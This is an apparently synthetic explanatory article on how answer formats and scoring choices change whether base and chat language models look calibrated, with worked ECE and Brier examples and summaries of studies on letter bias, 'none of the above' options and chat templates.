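# How answer format changes whether base and chat language models appear calibrated

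## Calibration, confidence and the four answer formats

A language model computes, for any stretch of text, the probability of each possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The model uses these probabilities to write its answer one token at a time, and they might also show how far to trust that answer. Calibration is the standard test of whether they do. A model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right, and likewise at every other level of confidence.

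The usual summary of the research is that base models are well calibrated and the chat models built on them are overconfident. Much of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams, which the model answers with a letter. Both conclusions can change when the answer format does, partly because the model behaves differently and partly because "confidence" then refers to a different number.

### Base models and chat models

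A base model is trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues whatever text it is given. To get an answer from it, researchers write a passage in which the answer would naturally come next. They often put several solved questions before the real one. This is called a few-shot prompt, and a prompt with no solved questions is called zero-shot.

A chat model is a base model that developers have trained further to follow instructions and converse. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) divides this further training into two stages. In instruction tuning, the model learns from instructions paired with suitable responses, usually still by predicting tokens. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training rewards the kinds of responses people prefer. The second stage seems more likely to harm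 calibration, because predicting text rewards a model for matching its probabilities to how often each continuation occurs, whereas a reward for good responses gives it no reason to keep any probability on the second-best response.

Chat models also use a chat template, an input layout with markers that separate the user's turns from the assistant's. A comparison between a base model and its chat version therefore tends to vary both the training and the prompt. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) separates the two by running each chat model with and without its template.

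### Two scores for calibration

Written as a formula, calibration requires that

P(answer is correct | confidence = p) = p, for every p between 0 and 1.

No finite test contains enough answers at exactly 0.70 or exactly 0.71 to check this directly. Researchers instead sort the answers into groups, or bins, of similar confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of those gaps, weighted by the size of the bin:

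ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |acc_b − conf_b|

Here N is the number of answers, n_b is the number in bin b, acc_b is the share of those that are correct, and conf_b is their mean confidence. A value of zero means perfect calibration.

The Brier score skips the bins. It is the mean squared difference between each confidence c and the outcome z, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/N) × Σ (c_i − z_i)²

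Lower is again better, but even a perfectly calibrated model will usually score above zero, because an answer given with 0.70 confidence is off by 0.30 if it is right and by 0.70 if it is wrong.

Suppose a model answers ten questions. It gives five answers at confidence 0.9, four of them right, and five at 0.6, two of them right. The first bin has a gap of 0.1 and the second a gap of 0.2, so the ECE is 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.15. The squared differences between confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong) add up to 2.25, so the Brier score is 2.25 / 10 = 0.225.

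If the same ten answers, six of them right, all had a confidence of 0.6, they would fall into one bin whose accuracy equals its confidence, and the ECE would drop to zero. But these confidences would be useless for deciding which answers to check, whereas the original ones helped separate right answers from wrong ones. The Brier score would get slightly worse, rising from 0.225 to 0.24. The difference is clearer in AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. It would fall from 0.71 to 0.5, which is chance.

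A model can get a low ECE by always stating a confidence near its average accuracy, so a low ECE does not show that its confidence is informative. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained the base model GPT-3 to state its confidence in arithmetic answers and compared it with a baseline that always gave the same probability. On multiplication and division problems, the baseline's calibration error was 8.5 percentage points and the trained model's was 19.0, though their Brier scores were almost equal. An honest forecaster can also get a high ECE. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (2025) gives an example in which a forecaster who reports the true probability of every event gets an ECE of at least one third, while one who always answers 0.5 gets an error that shrinks towards zero as the sample grows.

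For chat models, the more likely problem is that confidences cluster near the top of the scale. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, point out that when confidences fall within a narrow range, ECE mostly reflects overall accuracy. A model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 has an ECE of 0.04 on an easy test where it scores 95% and 0.49 on a hard one where it scores 50%, even though it assigns confidence the same way on both.

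The same arithmetic complicates comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every answer gets confidence q and a share a are correct, ECE is |a − q| and the Brier score is q² + a(1 − 2q). An overconfident model can therefore improve both scores just by getting more questions right. Chat training often changes accuracy as well as confidence, so a difference in ECE between a base model and its chat version may partly reflect a difference in accuracy.

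ECE also depends on whether a study scores only the model's top answer or every option. Suppose a model taking a four-option test always puts 0.95 on its top answer, splits the other 0.05 evenly, and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is 0.25 if only the top answer is scored, but 0.125 if all four options are, because three quarters of the entries are then unlikely options whose probabilities are only about 0.08 too low. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, scored top answers and noted that this makes ECE larger, while Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues scored all options. Raw ECEs from studies that differ in this way are not directly comparable.

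### What counts as confidence in each format

**Lettered choice.** The model sees a question with options marked A, B, C and D, and the prompt ends where the letter should come. The confidence is the option probability, meaning the probability the model gives to an option's label as the next token. Researchers commonly rescale the letters' probabilities to sum to one, since other tokens always receive some probability. That share can be large in chat models, which often open with "Sure" or "Certainly". Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore start the assistant's turn with "Answer:" and read the letter probabilities after it.

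**True/false.** The model is given a question and one proposed answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. Its confidence is P(True), the probability it gives to "True". In the version that Kadavath and colleagues used, "True" and "False" are themselves options (A) and (B), so P(True) is technically an option probability on a two-option question. The candidate probabilities in a lettered question must add up to one, but a true/false question presents each candidate separately, so a model can give 0.8 to "Canberra" and 0.5 to "Sydney". The proposed answer may come from the test's author or from the model itself. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) distinguishes reading the probability of "True" directly from estimating it by asking repeatedly and counting how often the model answers "True".

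**Short written answer.** With no options in view, the model writes a name, a number or a sentence. The most direct confidence is the string probability, the probability of that exact wording. It is a product over the tokens:

P(string | question) = P(token 1 | question) × P(token 2 | question, token 1) × …

Each token probability is at most one, so longer answers tend to get smaller products whether or not they are less likely to be true. Many studies therefore average the token probabilities, usually with the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n probabilities. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, remark that this has worked well in practice but has little theoretical justification so far. The geometric mean is a typical probability per token, not the probability of any event, and there is no particular reason for it to match a rate of correct answers.

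String scores also depend on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, took answers that five open chat models had already given and measured each answer's average token probability after different prompts. The mean score was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the original prompt, which asked for a best guess and a probability. The answers and their correctness had not changed, but the models looked underconfident after the bare question and overconfident after the original prompt.

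Meaning-level confidence does not depend on how an answer is worded. Researchers draw many answers from the model, group those that mean the same thing, and use the share in the largest group as the confidence.

**Long text.** String probability stops being useful when an answer runs to a paragraph or a page of reasoning. On the scientific questions that Müller and colleagues tested, average response length ranged from 286 tokens on the easiest dataset to 2,403 on the hardest. Even if a model gave every token a probability of 0.99, a 286-token response would have a string probability of about 0.06, and nearly all of the missing probability would reflect uncertainty about phrasing. Researchers can instead sample many responses, extract the final conclusion from each and measure how often the conclusions agree, or show the model its own full response and ask for P(True). A long text may also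 contain twenty claims, some true and some false, so researchers must decide what "correct" applies to before they can measure calibration.

Stated confidence is available in all four formats. The model includes a number such as "80%" or a phrase such as "fairly sure" in its reply, and the researcher uses the number as given or converts the phrase to one. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, for example, assign evenly spaced values between 0 and 1 to seven phrases from "very low" to "very high". Stated confidence is the only one of these measures an ordinary user can get from a single reply, because it doesn't require access to token probabilities. It is also the least closely related to the others, since the model may generate the text "80%" with probability 0.3 or 0.99. *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) therefore treats written probabilities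 separately from the probabilities of tokens, whole phrases and groups of phrases with the same meaning.

### One question in several formats

Suppose a model is asked "What is the capital of Australia?" with the options (A) Sydney, (B) Canberra, (C) Melbourne and (D) Perth, and it gives "B" a probability of 0.70. Without the options, the model writes its own answer and splits the same 0.70 among three wordings: "Canberra" (0.38), "It's Canberra" (0.20) and "The capital is Canberra" (0.12). Suppose also that the test consists of many questions on which the model's probabilities follow this pattern, and that the model answers 70% of them correctly in either format.

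| What the researcher reads | Confidence | Calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the label "B" | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 |
| Probability of the likeliest string, "Canberra" | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.312 |
| Probability of the meaning, all three strings added | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.210 |

The model is perfectly calibrated according to the first and third rows but badly underconfident according to the second, though it favours Canberra exactly as much as before. The 0.32 probability went to other ways of giving the same answer.

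The 0.38 may be exactly right as a forecast of text, since perhaps 38% of the passages that pose this question continue with the bare word "Canberra". It is wrong only as an estimate of how likely the answer is to be true, and next-token training does not train the model to estimate that.

Averaging over tokens does not solve this problem. If "Canberra" is one token, "It's Canberra" three and "The capital is Canberra" four, the geometric means are 0.38, 0.58 and 0.59. The least likely wording now has the highest score, and the three scores add up to 1.55. Adding the string probabilities does work, and Kuhn and colleagues define the probability of a meaning as this sum. In their example, a model gives 0.5 to "Paris" and 0.4 to "It's Paris", so the meaning Paris gets 0.9. Nobody can list every wording of an answer longer than a few words, so researchers sample instead. Canberra would be the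 answer in about 35 of 50 samples, give or take three.

Splitting an answer's probability across several wordings can change which answer ranks first as well as how confident the model looks. If the 0.70 were spread evenly over five wordings at 0.14 each, and "Sydney" held 0.20 in a single string, the most likely string would name the wrong city. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described this effect in GPT-2 and GPT-3, early base models, when researchers scored multiple-choice options by the probability of their full text. When the options for the most populous nation in North America were "USA" and "Canada", GPT-3 ranked "USA" higher, but when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA", it ranked "Canada" higher. An answer with many common synonyms is at a disadvantage because they share its probability. Using letters as answers removes this competition, since each option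 has only one label.

The distortion can also hide real miscalibration. A model might assign 0.95 to the meaning "Canberra", and to its chosen meaning on every other question in the test, but be right only 70% of the time. If the most likely wording of each answer has a probability of 0.70, the string probabilities show no calibration error. Good calibration on strings is therefore weak evidence that the model is calibrated on meanings, unless we know how it distributes probability across wordings.

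The table omits P(True) and stated confidence because the assumptions do not determine them. A model that assigns 0.70 to "B" could assign 0.55 to "True" when shown "Canberra", and write "95%" when asked how sure it is.

### The two questions

The example assumes that the total probability on Canberra stays at 0.70 when the options are removed, which may not hold for real models. Seeing the options can help a model that would not have recalled Canberra unaided, and it rules out every answer that is not on the list. A base model may therefore look calibrated on letters and miscalibrated on written answers for either of two reasons. The researcher may have measured the probability of one wording instead of the probability of its meaning, or the model's probabilities over meanings may be worse without the options. Better scoring can fix the first problem but not the second, which lies in the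 model itself. Kadavath and colleagues, who found large base models well calibrated on lettered questions, expected calibration to fail without visible options for the first reason, because "Washington" and a longer description of the same man would compete for probability. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, treat the lettered question as a special case in which a single token carries the whole meaning. The first question for the studies is why calibration on letters may not carry over to other formats, and how much of the failure remains after better scoring.

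Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found a higher ECE in the chat version of all six models they tested on lettered questions. This increase could reflect two different kinds of damage. Chat training may have exaggerated the option probabilities but kept their order, so that answers to which the base model gave probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8 now get 0.9 and 0.98. Temperature scaling can undo much of this damage by dividing the model's raw scores by a number T before turning them into probabilities. On a two-option question, T = 2 lowers 0.95 to 0.81 and leaves the same option preferred. Alternatively, training may have pushed the probabilities of right and wrong answers to nearly the same extreme value. The option probabilities would then have lost most of the information that distinguished right answers from wrong ones, and no single T could restore it.

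## Base models on lettered and true/false questions

The most direct way to test whether format matters is to keep the questions the same and change only the form of the answer. Much of base models' reputation for calibration comes from a 2022 experiment of this kind. Kadavath and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic tested models of four sizes, from 800 million to 52 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They studied only base models, except for a brief look at RLHF models, where using a single adjusted temperature largely removed the overconfidence.

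The questions included those from every multiple-choice task in BIG-Bench, a large collaborative collection of tests for language models. Others came from MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), TruthfulQA (questions that invite popular misconceptions), QuALITY (reading comprehension on long texts) and LogiQA (logic problems).

### Letters instead of full answers

The prompt had the following layout, shown here with the Australian question:

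```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Choices:
 (A) Sydney
 (B) Canberra
 (C) Melbourne
 (D) Perth
Answer:
```

A lettered question lists the possible answers with labels, and the model responds with a label, such as "(B)". BIG-Bench's default layout also lists the options, but it puts the word "choice:" before each one instead of a letter, and the model has to write out its answer in full. Calibration on BIG-Bench was better with letters. It was typically good without any solved examples in the prompt, and it improved with five. Larger models were better calibrated in almost all cases, and the largest was well calibrated even on LogiQA, which is hard for language models. Accuracy and calibration error had no noticeable correlation across the BIG-Bench tasks, so easy questions don't seem to explain the good calibration.

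Both layouts show the options, so comparing them tests whether it is better to pick a letter or to copy out a phrase. It does not test whether hiding the options would harm calibration by letting different wordings compete, as Kadavath and colleagues expected. A model that can copy "Canberra" from a list should rarely write "It's Canberra" instead, so competition between wordings should be mild, yet calibration was worse when the model copied the phrase. Kadavath and colleagues suggest that single-token answers are easier to calibrate. If so, some of the trouble with written answers occurs even when the options are shown.

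The gain from five examples is also hard to interpret. The examples came from the same test as the question, and for BIG-Bench from the same task, so they showed the subject and difficulty of the questions as well as the answer format.

### Answer and format

He, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating Uncertainty Calibration of Aligned Language Models under the Multiple-Choice Setting*, separated the layout from the rest. They worked with base models of 7 to 70 billion parameters from Llama, a family of open models made by Meta, and with chat versions of them. Their starting point was that a base model may not write a letter at all after "Answer:". It may start an explanation instead, or write something like "Let's think step by step". They therefore split the probability of a reply y to a question x into two factors:

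p(y | x) = p(y | x, F) × p(F | x)

F is the format of the reply, for example "begins with an option letter". The first factor, p(y | x, F), is the probability of this particular answer given that the model uses that format. The second, p(F | x), is the total probability of all replies in that format. The equation follows from summing over all possible formats. He et al. assume that each reply belongs to exactly one format, so only one term in the sum is nonzero.

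Suppose that after "Answer:" the four letters together get a probability of 0.30, and the other 0.70 goes to replies that don't start with one of them. If the most probable letter, "B", gets 0.21, that is the raw confidence. Rescaling the four letters' probabilities to sum to one gives a renormalised confidence of 0.21 / 0.30 = 0.70. In the notation above, p(F | x) is 0.30, p(y | x, F) is 0.70, and the raw confidence is their product.

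If the model is right on 70% of such questions, renormalised confidence is perfectly calibrated, while raw confidence is too low by 0.49. If it is right on only 50%, raw confidence is still too low, by 0.29, but renormalised confidence is too high by 0.20, so researchers would call the model underconfident or overconfident depending on which measure they used.

He et al. used raw confidence, which makes the effect of the format visible. With the plain format "A" and no solved examples, the base models were underconfident on MMLU and had a high ECE, because the letters together received little probability. With five solved examples, the letters received more probability and the models were well calibrated. In the other format, "(A)", the prompt ends with an opening bracket, which nearly forces the model to give a letter next. The difference between zero-shot and five-shot prompts was smaller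 with this format.

They concluded that the examples mainly change the format factor and leave the answer factor alone, then tested this by fine-tuning a model on the format only. If they are right, renormalising the letter probabilities should have most of the effect of five examples. Later measurements support this. *Mind the Gap* (2025) reports renormalised confidence on MMLU for newer base models, and for Llama 3.1 8B the ECE was 0.005 with no examples and 0.004 with five. Even the older Llama 2 7B, which answered only 39% of the questions correctly, had a zero-shot ECE of 0.012. Much of the apparent zero-shot underconfidence of base models was probably due to the low probability they assigned to starting with a letter.

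Renormalised scores are still sensitive to small formatting choices. The figures above use the probability of a token that includes the space before the letter, as in " B". When the researchers ended the prompt with the space and read the bare letter "B" instead, the zero-shot ECE of Llama 3.1 8B rose to 0.026. For Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, it rose from 0.017 to 0.074. Moving the options in front of the question raised the ECE of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.005 to 0.027 and cut its accuracy from 64% to 48%.

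Renormalising also discards information. In the example, 70% of the model's probability is on replies that do not begin with a letter, and some of those replies would go on to name an answer. The renormalised 0.70 is the model's confidence in Canberra when it must answer immediately with a letter. Treating it as the model's overall confidence in Canberra assumes that the other replies would favour Canberra as strongly as the letters do, and they may not.

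### Preferences for particular letters

Using letters avoids the competition between wordings, but a model's accuracy can then depend on which letter is correct. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the right answers of MMLU to one position and measured accuracy again. The base model llama-30B scored 53.1% with the answers in their original places, 68.2% when every right answer was at A, and 41.2% when every right answer was at D.

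This could be a preference for the token "A" or for whatever comes first in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, so that "B" could label an option in any position, and in another test removed them. In GPT-3.5 Turbo, an early chat model from OpenAI, shuffling made little difference, while removing the letters greatly reduced the bias. Removing them also reduced it in most of the other cases they studied. They concluded that a preference for certain letter tokens is a main cause. It is not the only one, since llama-30B still showed a pronounced bias without letters, and in two Llama 2 models the bias grew slightly on some tests. Solved examples did not reliably help either, as llama-30B went from avoiding C with no examples to favouring it with five.

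Zheng and colleagues model the probability of a label as proportional to a prior preference for that label multiplied by the model's belief in the option's content. Suppose the prior preferences are 0.40 for A, 0.25 for B, 0.20 for C and 0.15 for D, and the model's belief that Australia's capital is Canberra is 0.70, with 0.10 for each of the other cities. With these same beliefs, Canberra's label gets a probability of 0.28 / 0.34 = 0.82 if Canberra is at A and 0.105 / 0.19 = 0.55 if it is at D.

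An overall ECE can partly hide a model's bias toward certain option letters. When questions vary in difficulty, inflated confidences in A and deflated confidences in D can fall into the same bin and offset each other. Researchers can reduce the bias by asking each question several times with the options rotated and averaging each option's probability. Zheng and colleagues also estimate the model's prior for each letter from a small sample of rotated questions, then divide it out of the predictions on the rest.

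Some newer models still have such preferences. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) found that several models tended to avoid option D, but its test only changed the position of the right answer, so it could not show whether they avoided the letter or the last position. *Mind the Gap* found that Llama 3.1 8B had an ECE of 0.006 averaged over different orders of the options, so its good calibration on letters does not depend on one favorable order.

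### Options that give away the answer

A list of options may also contain clues to the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four open models the options without the question, after a few solved examples in the same format. In 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, the models scored significantly higher than they would have by always choosing the letter that was most often correct. The largest gain was 33 percentage points, for Llama 2 70B on HellaSwag, a test in which the model picks the most sensible continuation of a passage. People wrote the right answers in HellaSwag and a language model wrote the wrong ones, so Llama may have recognized the right answers by their style.

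The models did not seem to be reciting memorised tests. When Balepur and colleagues showed the question with blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times, accuracy was at or barely above the baseline. On MMLU and on ARC, a set of school science questions, the models did better when they saw all the options together than when they judged each one alone, so they were apparently using relations between the options. This can involve more than a superficial shortcut, since Llama 2 could sometimes infer the missing question. In one experiment, it first guessed the question and then answered its own guess. In 43 cases from ARC, it answered correctly after guessing a question that one of the options could answer, and 42% of these guesses matched the meaning of the original.

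Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested how well a small model could be trained to choose the correct answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. On held-out items it scored 39% on MMLU, where chance is 25%, and 41% on MMLU-Pro, a harder version with ten options, where chance is 10%. On the second version of TruthfulQA, which has two options, it scored 83%. Chandak and colleagues note that a model that can also see the question does not necessarily use clues in the options, so the models in other studies may not have used them.

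Clues of this kind are a problem for accuracy scores, but they need not affect calibration. A model that sees only the options, picks the right MMLU answer 39% of the time, and always assigns its choice a probability of 0.39 has an ECE of zero. Good calibration on lettered questions can therefore rest partly on knowledge of what right options tend to look like, which doesn't help when no options are given. The weakness in TruthfulQA is also relevant to the 2022 results, because earlier work had shown that picking the odd option out scored well on the original version.

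### None of the above

Even without such clues, a lettered question only requires the model to compare. Renormalised letter probabilities have the form

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

where s_i is the model's raw score for label i. Adding the same amount to every score leaves every p_i unchanged. If all the options are implausible, or all of them are attractive, the probabilities need not reflect it.

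Kadavath and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could judge each option on its own merits, so they replaced the last option in every question with "none of the above". In the Australian question, this replaces Perth, and Canberra remains correct. If the last option was the right answer, "none of the above" becomes correct, and the model has to reject every other option.

Accuracy on MMLU fell sharply when "none of the above" replaced option (D), and calibration got worse, especially for the new option. The 52B model chose it too rarely, even when given five or twenty solved examples. A general bias against the letter D cannot fully explain this, because option (D) was much better calibrated when it held an ordinary answer. The replacement can make a question ambiguous, such as one that asks for the best of several imperfect answers, but Kadavath and colleagues considered it sensible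 for the vast majority of MMLU.

The weakness persisted in much stronger models. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested 28 models on MMLU questions screened for ambiguity, and let the models reason before answering. Accuracy stayed close to normal when "none of the above" replaced a wrong answer, but fell by 30–50% when it replaced the right one. In that case, the accuracy of DeepSeek-V3, a large open chat model, fell from 90.8% to 65.7%. In a smaller analysis of GPT-4o-mini, the probability of the chosen letter fell by only about 0.03 on average when "none of the above" was correct, so the model's confidence almost certainly fell less than its accuracy.

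Training can make a chat model more likely to choose "none of the above" without necessarily teaching it when that answer is correct. Tam and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 chat model on questions that included this option. Its accuracy rose from 29% to 58% when "none of the above" was correct, but fell from 64% to 55% when it was wrong.

### True or false

The second change of form removes the competing options. Kadavath and colleagues took the right answer and one randomly chosen wrong answer to each question, and presented each separately:

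```
Question: What is the capital of Australia?
Proposed Answer: Canberra
Is the proposed answer:
 (A) True
 (B) False
The proposed answer is:
```

On BIG-Bench the 52B model was well calibrated except near the extremes, where it was overconfident. Answers with P(True) close to 1 were wrong more often than the probability implied, and answers with P(True) close to 0 were right more often. More capable models were both more accurate and better calibrated. The true/false result is better evidence of absolute judgement than the lettered result because each question presents only one candidate answer. It also suggests that the "none of the above" option itself caused part of the trouble, because the same models could reject wrong answers when asked about them one at a time.

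Random wrong options make this an easy test, though. Most multiple-choice questions have one or two tempting wrong answers and some that few people would choose. If Sydney is the only tempting wrong answer about Australia, a random draw from the three wrong cities leaves it out two times in three. The model can then confidently and correctly reject many implausible answers, which lowers the average calibration error.

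Munot (2026), in *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, measures this effect in three commercial "decision models", which return probabilities over a list of choices instead of writing text. On yes/no questions about single options, their ECE was between 0.03 and 0.09. Between 46% and 78% of the answers had a probability below 0.1, and nearly all of those were for wrong options. Without those answers, the ECE rose to between 0.08 and 0.18.

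Calibration on true/false questions also depends on the share of proposals that are true. Pairing each right answer with one wrong answer makes exactly half of them true. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on this mixture, so that of 100 proposals with a P(True) of 0.70, 70 are right and 30 are wrong. If all three wrong options from each question are presented instead of a random one, and the model's judgements stay the same, there will be about 90 wrong proposals at that level for the same 70 right ones. Only 44% will be true, and the model will look badly overconfident. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used all four options with recent base models, and the results varied widely from model to model.

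Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) ran stricter versions of both tests in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*. For each of seven models, including open Llama models and versions of ChatGPT, they kept only the questions that the model answered correctly in every order of the options. This removes most of the effect of letter preferences and lucky guesses. They then asked the model about each option separately. On MMLU questions without solved examples, Llama 3 70B accepted 97% of the right answers but rejected only 42% of the wrong ones. GPT-4o accepted 95% and rejected 73%. When "none of the above" replaced the right answer, Llama 3 70B chose it 23% of the time, about as often as a random guess would.

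Wang and colleagues infer that a model may pick the least incorrect option without classifying the others as wrong. They mostly measured accuracy, so their results do not directly contradict the good calibration found in 2022. A model that gives P(True) = 0.6 to many wrong answers and 0.9 to right ones will accept them all, but it still ranks right answers above wrong ones, and a simple rescaling might make its probabilities accurate. The results show that a model can consistently pick the best option but be unreliable at judging whether an option is true, and well-calibrated letter probabilities are evidence only of the first ability.

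True/false questions about listed options also leave out the harder case, in which the model judges an answer it wrote itself. A model's own wrong answers are ones to which it assigns relatively high probability, so if it gets Australia's capital wrong, it will write Sydney more often than Perth. When Kadavath and colleagues asked their models to judge their own written answers without solved examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and typically close to 0.5. Solved examples improved its calibration considerably. Models of every size were better at classifying answers as right or wrong when smaller models had written them.

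## Base and chat versions compared on the same options

Many developers release both a base model and the chat model they built from it. The most common way to test whether chat training harms calibration is to give both versions the same lettered questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), an early and much-cited example, plotted GPT-4's option probabilities on part of MMLU before and after further training. The ECE rose from 0.007 for the base model to 0.074 for the trained version.

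OpenAI scored all four options, which roughly halves the ECE of an overconfident model, so the trained GPT-4's ECE of 0.074 would have been roughly 0.15 if only top answers were scored. Base GPT-4 answered 86.4% of MMLU correctly. A model with that accuracy that put all its probability on one letter every time would have an all-option ECE of 0.068, so if the trained version was about as accurate, it put nearly all its probability on one letter for each question.

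Lost knowledge is unlikely to explain the difference in calibration, because the base and chat versions did equally well on average on the multiple-choice parts of the exams OpenAI tried. But this was only one model, and OpenAI did not disclose its training method.

### Six pairs, with and without the chat template

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison in 2026 with six pairs of open models. They tested each base model with a plain prompt ending in "Answer:", then tested its chat version with the same prompt and again in its chat template. The table shows accuracy and ECE on MMLU.

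| Model | Accuracy, base → chat with template | ECE, base | ECE, chat, no template | ECE, chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% → 69% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% → 79% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 68% → 73% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81% → 83% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49% → 58% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73% → 74% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

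ECE rose at both steps in every pair. On average, it went from 0.062 for the base models to 0.193 for the chat models without the template and 0.220 with it, so more than four fifths of the increase occurred without the template. Accuracy also rose. Higher accuracy normally lowers the ECE of an overconfident model, so the chat models' confidence must have grown considerably faster than their accuracy.

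Most runs probably used only 285 questions, or five for each MMLU subject, because fifteen of the eighteen accuracies in the original table are multiples of 1/285. With so few questions, even a perfectly calibrated model would get an ECE of about 0.04 or 0.05 by chance, so most of the base models did about as well as a model could on this test. The jump after chat training is far too large to be noise. The template's effect is less certain for any one model, and was only 0.002 for Qwen3 4B, but it went in the same direction all six times. The instruction also changed slightly with the template, from "The following is a multiple-choice question (with answer)" to "Answer the following multiple-choice question".

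Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues describe this experiment as scoring all four options, but its results are only consistent with scoring the top answer. If all four were scored, a model that is right 58% of the time could not get a Brier score above about 0.32, and Gemma 3 4B got 0.416 with its chat template. *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by reporting two errors, one for the chosen option and one for all the options.

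Chat Gemma 3 4B's Brier score of 0.416 was barely better than the 0.419 that a model would get by being completely certain of every answer and right 58% of the time. Its option probabilities, taken at face value, were therefore little more useful than complete certainty. Llama 3.1 70B was much less extreme, with a Brier score of 0.143 in the template, compared with 0.207 for complete certainty at the same accuracy.

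### Judging each option separately

In a second experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model the question and its options, named one option as the answer, and asked whether it was correct. They did this for each of the four options, so a quarter of the proposed answers were correct.

| Model | ECE of P(True), base | Brier, base | ECE, chat, no template | ECE, chat, with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
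| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.191 | 0.193 | 0.280 | 0.233 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.027 | 0.099 | 0.074 | 0.113 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.164 | 0.173 | 0.227 | 0.214 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.133 | 0.142 | 0.234 | 0.194 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.021 | 0.188 | 0.578 | 0.655 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.043 | 0.180 | 0.240 | 0.318 |

The chat models were again worse calibrated than their base models in every pair. But three of the base models, Llama 3.1 8B and both Qwen models, were now badly calibrated too. The ECEs here cover all four options, so they are not directly comparable with those for lettered answers. Still, scoring all the options usually lowers ECE, so the change in scoring alone is unlikely to have caused the rise from 0.066 to 0.191 in base Llama 3.1 8B.

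The base model's ECE of 0.19 is plausibly explained by only one in four options being true. If the model gave every option a probability of about 0.44, that alone would produce this ECE. Kadavath and colleagues saw something similar in 2022, when their base models, prompted without solved examples, gave a P(True) close to 0.5 to their own written answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave no solved examples either, so their result may partly reflect that base models need a few before they use "True" and "False" sensibly.

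Base Gemma 3 4B has the lowest ECE in the table, 0.021, but its P(True) was no more useful for judging the answers than giving every option 25%. That constant forecast would have an ECE of zero and a Brier score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, and Gemma's Brier score was 0.188. The model still picked the right letter 49% of the time, about twice as often as chance, so its knowledge of the questions affected its choice of letter but hardly affected its P(True). Base Gemma 3 27B had an ECE of 0.043 and an only slightly better Brier score of 0.180.

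Llama 3.1 70B was the only one of the six base models that was both calibrated and informative on separate judgements. Chat training made results worse on average, and the template no longer had a consistent effect, raising ECE for Llama 3.1 70B and both Gemma models and lowering it for the other three.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues also asked the models to state their confidence in each option, as a percentage or as one of seven phrases. For percentages, the average ECE was 0.393 in the base models, 0.549 in the chat models without the template and 0.608 with it. The base models had the lowest error but were still poorly calibrated.

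Part of the trouble comes from asking about one option at a time. Within the chat template, a model's confidences in the four options of a question added up to 198% to 315% on average, depending on the measure, though only one option could be right. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 chat and reasoning models to give probabilities for all the options together, and rescaled them when they did not sum to one. Over six sets of questions, not all of them multiple choice, the models stated 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time. They were mostly underconfident on science trivia and SAT reading questions, both of which were easy for them. The two studies used different tests and mostly different models, so the gap between their results has several possible causes. But "chat models are overconfident" is clearly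 too broad a description of stated confidence, even when the models can see the options.

### The same answer from the user or the assistant

A chat template also lets researchers put an answer in the assistant's turn, as though the model had given it, or in the user's turn, and then ask the model how likely the answer is to be correct. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did this for every option, including those the model would never have chosen.

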